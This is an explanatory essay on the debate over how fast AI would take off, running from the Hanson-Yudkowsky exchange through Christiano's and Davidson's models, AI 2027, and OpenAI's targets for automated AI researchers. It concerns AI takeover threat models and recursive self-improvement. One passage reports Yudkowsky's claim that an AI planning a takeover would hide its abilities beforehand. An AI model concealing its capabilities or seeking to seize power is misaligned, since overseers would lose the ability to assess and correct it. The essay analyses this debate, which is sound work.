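# Whether AI Developers' Targets for Automated AI Researchers Vindicated Fast-Takeoff Thinkers

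## The dispute over how fast AI would take off, 2008 to 2021

In October 2025, OpenAI set dates for automating its own work, with an AI research intern due by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. People who follow AI asked whether this proved right the fast-takeoff thinkers, who had long predicted that AI would suddenly and far surpass human ability once it could do AI research.

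"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff (some writers say "hard takeoff" or "foom") lasts days to months and starts in a world that AI has not yet changed much. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the world before much stronger AI arrives, though the whole transition may still take only a few years. Both camps expect machines to become far more capable than people, but they disagree about how that will happen. The disagreement is active again. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes fast takeoff as top of mind in AI circles but argues that self-improvement, though real, will not produce one.

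The idea behind the dispute dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Later writers used the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but almost nothing about how fast. It holds whether a machine needs ten years or an afternoon to design a slightly better successor.

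### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, used their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, to argue about how fast AI would take off. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a second debate, held in person in 2011.

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It sells almost nothing, keeps its improvements to itself and uses each better tool to build more, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968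 Engelbart's team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Despite a long head start on the most powerful invention of its century and an explicit plan to use its tools to improve those same tools, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that no small team can supply them by having a few big ideas first.

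Hanson also listed the conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead of the rest. The gap widens when a design depends on a few crucial choices or when an early win makes the next one easier. It narrows when information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms depend on one another's inputs. Hanson noted that the form of life humans belong to seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with these factors and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not.

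The Engelbart case is weaker evidence than it looks. His tools helped people think, but people still did the thinking, with the same brains and at the same speed as before. So the case bears more on AI that assists human researchers than on AI that replaces them.

Yudkowsky's own argument started from that unchanged brain. Natural selection produced brains, and brains produced science, but the products hardly ever reached back to alter the process that made them. Discoveries fed on discoveries while the human brain ran underneath, much the same as it was when people invented farming. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no such fixed layer. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, put the contrast into two equations. Let *y* be ability, *t* time and *m* a rate of improvement. If an improver of constant strength does the work, then

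y = mt,

which is a straight line. If ability itself does the improving, then

dy/dt = my, with the solution y = e^(mt),

which is compound interest. Yudkowsky expected a whole chain of loops like this either to fizzle quickly or to run away. A gentle climb at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

One commenter under the post pointed out that *m* can take any value in the second equation, and a small *m* gives a slow exponential. Without an estimate of *m*, nobody can use the equation to predict a date, or even to choose between days and decades. The form of the feedback matters too. Suppose dy/dt = my^k, where *k* is how strongly present ability feeds into further progress. If *k* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last; if *k* is 1, every doubling takes the same time; and if *k* is above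 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and on paper *y* reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky was betting, roughly, that a self-improving AI would not progress at a human pace with *k* near 1. He declined to fit any formula because he thought real history would contain jumps and bottlenecks, and that recursion would magnify them.

Recursion was Yudkowsky's main argument for a jump, but he had others. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, which he took as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold where a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. More computing power could also cause a jump. An AI might be improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. If it then rented or seized ten thousand times as much hardware, and this made it only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years, and every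 later improvement would run on the larger base. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, where the same physics applies at every size but the pile goes critical when someone adds enough.

The part of the post most relevant to OpenAI's target dates concerns insight. Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook of the field. The real "foom" would begin then, although he allowed that an AI might reach that point in the middle of a cascade that had started earlier. Another commenter inferred, as Yudkowsky had not, that the world might have years or decades of warning if the explosion has to wait for an AI that can rewrite an AI textbook.

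Hanson also expected growth to accelerate sharply, extrapolating from the earlier jumps that farming and industry had brought. He and Yudkowsky disagreed over an economy that doubles every month, which would multiply output about four thousand times in a year. Yudkowsky thought this too slow for a self-improving AI. Hanson disputed the idea that a single small project would capture the gains.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

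By 2013 the two sides had traded analogies for years, and Yudkowsky tried to identify the underlying disagreement in a technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". It recast the dispute as one about returns on investment. The question was how much additional intelligence results from putting some amount of intelligence into improving an AI, and whether that gain is enough to drive a larger round of improvement next time. Growth keeps accelerating if the returns hold up and stalls if they fall quickly enough.

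Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence on the size of the returns. He had already argued in 2008 that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and did not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further increase in brainpower. He took that as a lower limit on what a designer could achieve.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post that recounts this history, highlights Yudkowsky's argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected the density of transistors on a chip to keep doubling about every eighteen months, even after machines had become superintelligent. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass for them in under 21 hours. Yudkowsky questioned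 why they would still need eighteen months to produce the next chip, when they could do eighteen months' thinking in 47 seconds.

No one takes the 47 seconds literally, since factories and physical experiments do not speed up along with thought, and Astral Codex Ten makes the same reservation. But the example weakens any forecast that extends an old growth rate past the point where machines take over the research. It does not show how much the slow inputs, such as fabrication and computing time for experiments, would limit the gains from faster thought. That question comes up repeatedly in later arguments about automated AI research.

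### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" and its test

Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading, so his version of the gradual view became less convincing. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, took up the argument for a gradual takeoff in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds".

Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so it comes first, and that a somewhat worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still have nearly as much effect on the world. He concluded that people should expect to live with very powerful AI, and the upheaval it causes, before incredibly powerful AI exists. He guessed that the gap between the two would be years, rather than months or decades. He thought the history of technology supported him, with nuclear weapons as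 the biggest exception. He also pointed out that the name "slow takeoff" was misleading in one respect, because on his view AI would transform the world *sooner*, before the final breakthrough.

He proposed a way to test the disagreement: a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If output doubles in *n* years, its annual growth rate *g* satisfies (1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1.

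| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| About 23 years (recent experience) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano also gave a version with an eight-year doubling of world output before a two-year one. Even a four-year doubling would be extreme, since it requires growth of about 19% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts growth of 20 to 30% a year at roughly ten times the current rate, and cites a colleague's draft that uses that range to define transformative AI.

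The word "complete" in the test means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling starts. Without that requirement, any one-year doubling would pass, because it also falls within a four-year interval in which output doubles. Suppose an economy grows 3% one year, then 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%, and then doubles. In the four years before the doubling, it grew by a factor of 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48, or about 2.2, so Christiano's side wins, although only five years separate ordinary growth from a one-year doubling. If growth instead stays at 3% until the year of the doubling, output rises by about 13% over the preceding four years, and the fast side wins.

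Christiano considered the chimpanzee comparison the strongest argument for a fast takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each involved about a fourfold increase in neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. If an AI slightly weaker than the final one is like a chimpanzee compared with a human, it will be nearly useless, and people will see little happen before the final one arrives. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability. AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they would find such an easy gain early. The Astral Codex Ten post accepts this answer and concludes that the comparison should not count for much. The answer seems good against the claim that evolution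 shows a jump is likely, but less effective against the weaker claim that such jumps are possible. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He argued that before there is AI that is excellent at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, which will already have sped up research.

### The discussion of 2021

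In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat and then argued with Christiano in several sessions. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, joined some of them.

Yudkowsky first objected to how Christiano had described his side. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff economic growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without pausing at 30%. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone more or less at once, with no year of 3,000% growth. He readily denied that output would first double over four years, but he thought output was the wrong thing to watch.

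He had two sorts of reason for expecting so little beforehand, one of them economic. Governments restrict house building and the approval of medicines, so cleverness alone adds little to output. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining time went to getting permission. A self-driving system might exist for years before it was licensed, but an AI able to overthrow governments would not need a licence. Astral Codex Ten adds a related point of Yudkowsky's, that an AI planning a takeover would have reason to hide its abilities, which would make visible progress level off just before the takeover.

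Yudkowsky's other sort of reason was technical. He argued that smooth changes in inputs can produce abrupt changes in outputs, and his example was again nuclear. In a reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After ten thousand generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown to about 22,000 times its starting size. The mathematics is sound, but the growth is dramatic because fission generations are so short. If each generation of AI takes three months to build, a factor of 1.001 would take about 170 years to produce a doubling. Whether crossing a threshold in self-improvement produces an explosion depends on how far past it the first system is and how long each cycle takes.

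Christiano proposed tracking how long a given AI, left to itself, would take to "foom". He expected that time to fall fairly steadily, perhaps halving every year. An AI that could foom in a month would then arrive years before one that could do it in a day, and would foom first. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. Cotra suggested that both men imagined a threshold below which an AI would never foom. They differed on whether the first AI above it would take a long or a short time.

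Even Christiano, who was on the slow-takeoff side of this exchange, expected the final stretch to be fast. He thought that AI would at some point double the speed of the entire field of AI research, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the endless series would add up to one year, though bottlenecks would presumably stop it somewhere.

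They also argued over the best-known jump in recent AI, the victory of DeepMind's programs at Go. Christiano estimated that earlier Go programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's strongest system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or sixteen years of progress at the old rate. After adjustments, he put it about ten years ahead of trend, which he admitted was a lot more than his first guess of five. He attributed the jump to the money a large laboratory had brought to a field previously occupied by hobbyists and small teams. He said nobody could make a similar jump with general AI, because by then an industry with trillions of dollars of cumulative investment would be working on it. Yudkowsky pictured the jump coming from a prototype in an obscure part of that industry, one that no competitor had thought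 worth funding.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had one fairly concrete disagreement about the run-up to takeoff. Christiano described hundreds of billions of dollars going into automated AI research at a single company, huge expansions of chip manufacturing, and trillions in investment, mostly in hope of later profit. Yudkowsky replied that all this sounded close to forbidden on his model. But he allowed for much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar business in AI companions, and said another ten years of big but unspectacular AI would surprise him only mildly.

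Attempts to turn the rest of the dispute into bets mostly failed. Christiano expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, to start small and then perhaps double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano was exasperated by claims that events such as the Go result had proved gradualists wrong. He said a view that forecasts nothing distinctive before the end should not take credit for what happens along the way. That standard is fair, and it also applies to OpenAI's target dates, which can support the fast-takeoff view only where that view predicted something its critics denied.

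### Five separate predictions

"Fast takeoff" bundles together claims that different people held with different degrees of conviction. Pulled apart, they come to five.

1. AI research done by AI is the decisive loop. Yudkowsky held this in 2008, when he called recursive self-improvement the biggest of his reasons for expecting a hard takeoff. Hanson doubted it, on the strength of Engelbart and the thousands of small insights. Christiano largely accepted it: he thought AI would go mainly into improving hardware and software, and that it would automate AI research by degrees. Evidence for this prediction therefore counts against Hanson far more than against Christiano. Yudkowsky, oddly, was cool in 2021 towards the milestone that OpenAI later chose. AI doing *all* of AI research sounded to him like something that would happen only after the end of the world.

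2. Progress jumps at a threshold and does not speed up gradually. This was Yudkowsky's claim in both debates, from the AI that learns to do AI theory to the reactor that goes critical. Hanson and Christiano both rejected it. It is the main technical difference between Yudkowsky and Christiano, and the mere existence of AI researchers, without a record of how their ability grew, cannot decide it.

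3. One project gets far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky argued for this in 2008 and still thought it plausible in 2021. Hanson made it his chief target. Econlib (2013), an economics site, marked the release of the debate as a book with a post that took Hanson's side, holding that any superintelligence would arrive in a gradual and decentralised manner, with no dramatic first-mover advantage. Christiano agreed with Hanson here, because heavy investment by many firms leaves few large gains for one of them to find alone.

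4. The economy is little changed beforehand. Yudkowsky stated this most plainly in 2021, and Christiano's output test is aimed squarely at it. World output has so far met neither of the test's two conditions, and the test gives no verdict until one of them occurs. Ordinary growth in the meantime fits Yudkowsky's picture, and it fits Christiano's equally well if the upheaval has yet to start.

5. The passage from human level to far beyond takes days to months. Of the five, Yudkowsky held this one most loosely. Cotra recalled him saying that the gap between subhuman and superhuman AI might be two hours in the middle of an explosion, or a couple of years if progress resembled the scaling-up of AlphaGo, and he agreed with her summary. She remarked that a couple of years was basically Christiano's own figure; Christiano ruled out only the two hours. Definitions add to the confusion. As AI Impacts,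 a research group, reports, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reserves "fast" for minutes to days and "moderate" for months or years, and uses "slow" for decades or centuries. By Bostrom's scale Christiano was a moderate. The "slow" takeoff that he defended against Yudkowsky was a few years of accelerating upheaval, with an economy growing at several times any rate the world has known.

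## How automated AI research became the centre of the dispute, 2022 to October 2025

By the time OpenAI set its dates, most people who expected a gradual takeoff also expected AI to automate AI research. The dispute was now about whether AI would take over the work piece by piece, with people still doing the rest, or whether some system would pass a threshold and no longer need them.

### A threshold or "boring automation"

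The two pictures appear side by side in a June 2022 exchange between Christiano and two of Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger answered critics who thought MIRI had overemphasized the idea. They wrote that most people who discussed the subject at all around 2008 believed either that AI could not far exceed humans or that growth would continue as usual if it did. They saw recursive self-improvement as a simple argument against both views.

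Soares and Bensinger conceded that Yudkowsky's best guess in those days had been a "seed AI", a small, clean program that its makers understood and that would take over improving itself. Deep learning instead produced huge networks that nobody understands in detail. They concluded that people might fumble their way to a general AI that could do drastic things before it improved itself much, because such a messy mind might find it easier to master nanotechnology than to redesign itself.

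One commenter thought this history was too kind to MIRI, because its predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a seed AI as well as argue about self-improvement. The objection seems right, and it matters for OpenAI's targets. In 2008 Yudkowsky meant a program that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Today's systems have no special insight into their own workings, and when they do AI research they may mostly select data, tune settings and improve training tasks, much as human engineers do. People now call both "recursive self-improvement", so the arrival of the second kind can easily be mistaken for confirmation of a prediction about the first.

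Christiano replied that the post had missed his disagreement. He accepted that AI would improve AI, and said Hanson did too. Hanson had even speculated that within a few years of the first uploaded brains, stranger AI systems would be able to double their own productivity in weeks. Christiano rejected a particular picture of the process, which he attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares. In that picture, early AI can improve some parts of its own design, but the gains run out because the rest still depends on people. Later, a single innovation lets AI improve enough of the design for each gain to lead to a larger one. Progress then speeds up without human help, though people had been doing most of the research until that moment.

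Christiano saw improving AI as one human activity among many. He expected an AI about as good as people at most things to become superhuman at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. He guessed, using what he called made-up numbers, that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it did so at AI research. Within a research project, machines would do some parts while people still added value in others, so the acceleration would take years. Companies could share the improvements as they share research now. He saw every step towards "boring automation of R&D", such as models that write mediocre code and save engineers a little time, as evidence for this view. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) had conceded that catastrophically risky AI might exist soon and that the world might not agree on the danger beforehand, but there too he denied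 that an AI's ability to improve itself was a special threshold.

He also predicted that when AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, with about $1 trillion as his middle estimate. He expected the leading systems to come from large laboratories that spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on computing. He thought any single clever idea would cut the computing needed for an impressive result by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, but not a hundred. He asked Soares for predictions in return.

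Soares declined to forecast the field's next five years, saying that his views were not definite enough. He also said that recursive self-improvement was not the crux for him. In his view, something quite ordinary in natural selection had carried humans past a threshold, and he expected similar shocks with or without self-improvement. He added that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds.

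Another reply on his side concerned where the other thresholds might lie. Humans evolved no separate mental equipment for biochemistry and astrophysics but use the same brain for both, and most of the sciences appeared within a few centuries of one another. On this argument, an AI that could really do one science would be able to do them all, so many abilities would arrive together. This is a reasonable argument that general ability is a single thing, but a weaker argument that it would arrive suddenly. A few centuries is fast only compared with evolution, and an AI could acquire general ability slowly.

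### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified the gradual view. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. A task counts once a business could profitably hand it to AI with less than a year's work on reorganisation, even if no business has done so. Davidson's measure therefore depends on what AI is able to do, whereas Christiano's test, which uses output doublings, depends on the effects.

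Davidson's model starts from a guess at how much computation it would take to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and his middle guess was 10^36 operations. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase how much developers can buy. The model combines all three into a single quantity called effective compute. An earlier Open Philanthropy forecast had assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at steady rates, but Davidson made the rates depend on the amount of research being done, including research by AI.

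The length of takeoff then depends on how much effective compute full automation needs compared with 20% automation, and on how fast effective compute grows in between. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much. He thought effective compute would likely grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. Covering a factor of 10,000 takes nearly six years at a steady fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold.

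His probabilities, on the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2100, were as follows.

| Length of takeoff | All cognitive work, from 20% to 100% | AI research only, from 20% to 100% | All cognitive work, if human-level AI needs only about 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
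| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The first two columns differ because Davidson expected AI research to be automated ahead of most other work. AI can learn from plenty of existing code, the work seldom involves physical objects, and AI researchers can adopt new tools without approval from regulators or customers. So when AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work, it should already be doing more than 20% of AI research, and a takeoff measured from that point begins with research already speeding up. At a cautious 20% of research tasks, Davidson estimated that progress would be about 1.3 times as fast as without AI; at 40%, about 1.8 times. In his simulations, help from AI cut the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. If takeoff is measured from the earlier point when AI can do 20% of AI research, much of the head start disappears and takeoff looks longer.

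A gradual takeover of research by AI can still end abruptly, even without a sudden discovery. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people put all their effort into the rest, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. According to *Examples of AI increasing AI progress*, a discussion of early cases in which AI helped to build AI, AI's share of the improvements in most continuous models rises from 60% to 90%, 98%, 99.5% and finally 100%. If these are treated as shares of the work, the first four figures give speeds of 2.5, 10, 50 and 200 times the original, so going from 98% to 99.5% quadruples the speed. The actual speeds would be lower because real research has delays that no amount of thinking removes.

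The size of the gap between 20% and 100% is the weakest part of the model. The evidence for a small gap comes largely from comparing brains. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and a network three times as large would take about ten times as much computation to train. If a chimpanzee's brain could not do a fifth of human work even with the right training, the gap might be only tenfold. The history of automation suggests the gap could be large. Most people in 1700 worked on farms, and technology may since have automated more than 80% of the mental tasks they did without coming close to automating the rest. AI could likewise reach 20% through speed, memory and vast experience, then take decades to master the remaining tasks. Davidson noted that the comparison with brains ignores this possibility because it treats intelligence as a single scale, as his own model does.

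Davidson expected the step from human-level AI to AI far beyond people to take less than a year. One of his examples shows why. In it, 20,000 good researchers now need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years. By the time human-level AI exists, a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. Training an AI takes so much more computing than running it that a developer could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the computers used in training. If every copy worked as productively as a person, dividing the work among them gives about two weeks, though Davidson's own figure was roughly a month. The doubtful assumption is that 100 million researchers could work side by side without waiting for one another or for experiments.

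Davidson was in the gradual camp, but he also gave some weight, though not much, to Yudkowsky's prediction that the economy would change little. He put a 15% chance on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, which corresponds to about 6% of cognitive tasks, before some AI was able to disempower humanity. He guessed that AI could go from doing 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years, but that businesses would take about ten years to put it to use, even if it did what people wanted. A laboratory with a very capable system might also prefer to use it on its own research and leave products for later.

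Davidson's model assumes that progress will be continuous, so none of this is evidence that it will be. He separately estimated about a 6% chance of a large discontinuity near human level, which he defined as more than ten years of progress at the old rate in one step, though he said this had not been his main subject. The model does show that a continuous takeoff can be very short. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even without any jump. He repeatedly warned that his numbers could easily change.

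Davidson soon focused on the possibility of a fast takeoff without a jump. In a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (Davidson, 2024), he guessed that software had supplied about half of recent AI progress and warned that software progress might speed up dramatically once AI could fully automate AI research. Forethought took up the same question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* To the objection that experiments and training runs take time however clever the researchers are, Forethought answers that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so both might keep getting quicker. By September 2026, senior people at the AI companies had also taken up the subject. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists among its co-authors Davidson, Jakub Pachocki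 of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning.

### The reply that the jump was never due yet

AI improved fairly smoothly through 2023 and 2024, which some people took as evidence for a gradual takeoff. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length in a "chain of thought" before it answers. *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, posted that month on the forum LessWrong, argued that such models made a sudden takeoff less likely. If extra thinking time can substitute for extra training, developers can preview the next model's abilities by giving the current one a hundred times as much computing power per question. Dangerous abilities would then appear first in a slow, expensive form, rather than all arriving together with a new model.

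Other commenters disputed this. One doubted that any amount of thinking time would let GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, solve hard competition mathematics. Another suggested that an expensive reasoning model might discover a far more efficient kind of AI, which could then improve itself much faster. A third expected self-improvement to take months, which would still be a sharp takeoff for most purposes.

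In the same discussion, a commenter gave the fast camp's standard answer to smooth progress, which was that nobody had expected things to move "quickly and discontinuously" until AI could do AI research and improve itself. The commenter admitted that the smoothness before then had been mildly surprising, but said that most of the historical dispute had not been about that period. When the post's author replied that AI was already doing AI research, the commenter agreed that "a tiny bit" was happening but dismissed most of the examples. The commenter considered code written by AI a poor measure of AI research, and generating training data with AI a narrow case.

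This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky in 2008, when he tied the discontinuity he expected to an AI that understands AI theory as researchers do, but it oversimplifies the views of the whole camp. Soares had said two years earlier that self-improvement was not his crux and that an AI might do drastic things without much of it. In 2021, Yudkowsky had expected the world to end before AI research was fully automated, and had argued for abrupt jumps from other causes. By Christiano's 2021 standard, the reply also means that impressive progress before AI does AI research does not count in favour of the fast view.

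The commenter offered to bet at 2:1 that Christiano's output test would go against Christiano. If that means staking two to win one, the offer implies a probability of at least two-thirds that the fast side wins. In 2018, Christiano had put the probability at about one-third. The two forecasts differ by a factor of two, which is less than the tone of the argument suggests. The commenter argued that AI was growing in power much faster than in economic value, and that automated research would widen the gap.

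The post's author replied that there seemed to be no magical threshold between AI that does 99.99% of the work and AI that does all of it, and estimated that AI was already closer to doing 20% of it than 1%. Another participant estimated the gain from coding assistants before o1 at only 5 or 10%. By the simple calculation above, though, an AI that did 99.99% of the work would already have made research up to ten thousand times as fast, so most of any drastic change would come before the last task is automated.

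Vocabulary caused part of the confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers take "slow" to mean "a long way off", and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Christiano had acknowledged the same problem in 2018. In Davidson's model, if the difficulty of human-level AI is held fixed, a takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years, because weaker AI has contributed less along the way.

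### *AI 2027* and *Foom & Doom*

In April 2025, *AI 2027* combined the two pictures in a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. Kokotajlo had helped Davidson explain the 2023 model and had tried it with his own assumptions. He cut the computation needed for human-level AI from 10^36 operations to 3 × 10^29, and the gap between 20% and full automation from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. With these more aggressive inputs, the continuous model produced something close to an old-fashioned intelligence explosion, with AI doing 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, followed by a singularity in mid-2028.

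*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which focuses its AI on AI research before anything else. In early 2026 its agents help it improve algorithms one and a half times as fast as it could without them. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any human. Overall progress is only about four times as fast, because the company still has to wait for experiments and lacks good judgement about which ones to run. By September a successor that outdoes any human researcher is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

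In this scenario, each system helps to build the next, people matter less at each stage, and bottlenecks keep the gains much smaller than the increase in labour. No single insight sets off the explosion. These are the mechanisms Christiano described, but AI goes from matching the best human coder to far surpassing all humans in under a year, before the world economy has come close to doubling. By Christiano's output test, the scenario would probably count as a fast takeoff. As a scenario, it is evidence of what informed people considered plausible, and of how far a gradual mechanism could go towards producing a sudden result.

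Two months later Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might be built on the principles of the brain, defended the older kind of foom in a pair of essays called *Foom & Doom*. He thought superintelligence would come from a different kind of AI, not from language models. It would be built around a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet found, though in his view the human cortex shows that one is possible. A small group might discover the method and use it to train such an AI with surprisingly little computing.

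Byrnes based his expectation of a sudden takeoff on how language models learn. They imitate human writing, so they became useful while they were still poor at working things out for themselves. An AI that learned without imitation, he argued, would look like a toy until it could figure things out about as well as a person, and by then it would need very little further research to reach superintelligence. He guessed between zero and 30 person-years, compared with the millions implied by *AI 2027*. He expected the takeoff to be sharp even if the AI did nothing to improve itself, and to begin in a world not very different from today's.

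Byrnes still expected a sudden jump in AI capability, but he did not think it depended on AI automating AI research. *AI 2027* predicted that automated research would make progress faster and faster, without a sudden jump. OpenAI's targets rest on language models, so they bear much more directly on *AI 2027*. If the company reached its second target, Byrnes would have been wrong about how far language models can go, but he could still be right about what comes after them.

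Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied with two probability estimates, stressing that he had not thought hard about either. If human-level AI came before 2035, he put about 65% on language models having scaled up to it, or at least to the full automation of AI research. He gave perhaps 30% to superintelligence being built basically by scaling language models. The gap between the estimates suggests a compromise with Byrnes, in which language models automate AI research and the faster research then produces a new and better kind of AI. Whether that would feel like a jump depends on how much better the new kind is, and neither of them had much evidence on this.

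### Opinion just before the targets

Yudkowsky made a partial concession in 2025. He had argued in a 2008 essay that people misjudge the scale of intelligence by picturing a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, when the two are almost at the same point on any scale that includes mice and possible superintelligences. Many readers took this to mean that AI would pass through the human range very quickly. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, wrote that he had long considered this the clearest example of Yudkowsky and his allies being badly wrong.

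Another commenter objected that the essay was about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's and gave no timetable for getting there. Shlegeris agreed that he had been careless. Yudkowsky then said there was nothing to take back, and that he had indeed been wrong about how long AI would take to go from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". The word "apparently" qualifies his admission, and a further commenter asked whether "village idiot" was a sensible description of today's systems. Still, he had conceded that AI was crossing the human range more slowly than he had expected, which is evidence against one form of the claim that takeoff lasts days to months. He had always expected most of the speed to come once AI does AI research, and his concession does not cover that stage.

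The commenter who had corrected Shlegeris also used Christiano's definition to argue against the gradual side. Christiano expected upheaval beforehand, including economic growth of, say, 50% a year, but in 2025 AI had made no discernible difference to world output. Someone suggested that takeoff had already begun in an uneven form that nobody had modelled, with AI better than most people at some things and already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The commenter answered that the world was plainly not yet transformed. Anyone who believed that takeoff had started, or who expected events on the schedule of *AI 2027*, was therefore describing what Christiano would call a *fast* takeoff, though the commenter held neither view.

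This is a good argument against combining two popular opinions, that superintelligence is two or three years away and that takeoff will be slow. It doesn't apply to someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s, since the economy would have time to change first. But it does show that the evidence was mixed, because AI ability had risen gradually, as Christiano predicted, while the economy had stayed ordinary, as Yudkowsky predicted.

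People inside the AI companies had begun to speak openly of AI improving itself. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that in May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms, including some used to train the models it runs on. At the launch of GPT-5 that summer, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the new model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", because earlier models had helped generate its training data. He did not say that the loop had begun, and a year earlier the fast-takeoff camp had called this sort of data generation a narrow case.

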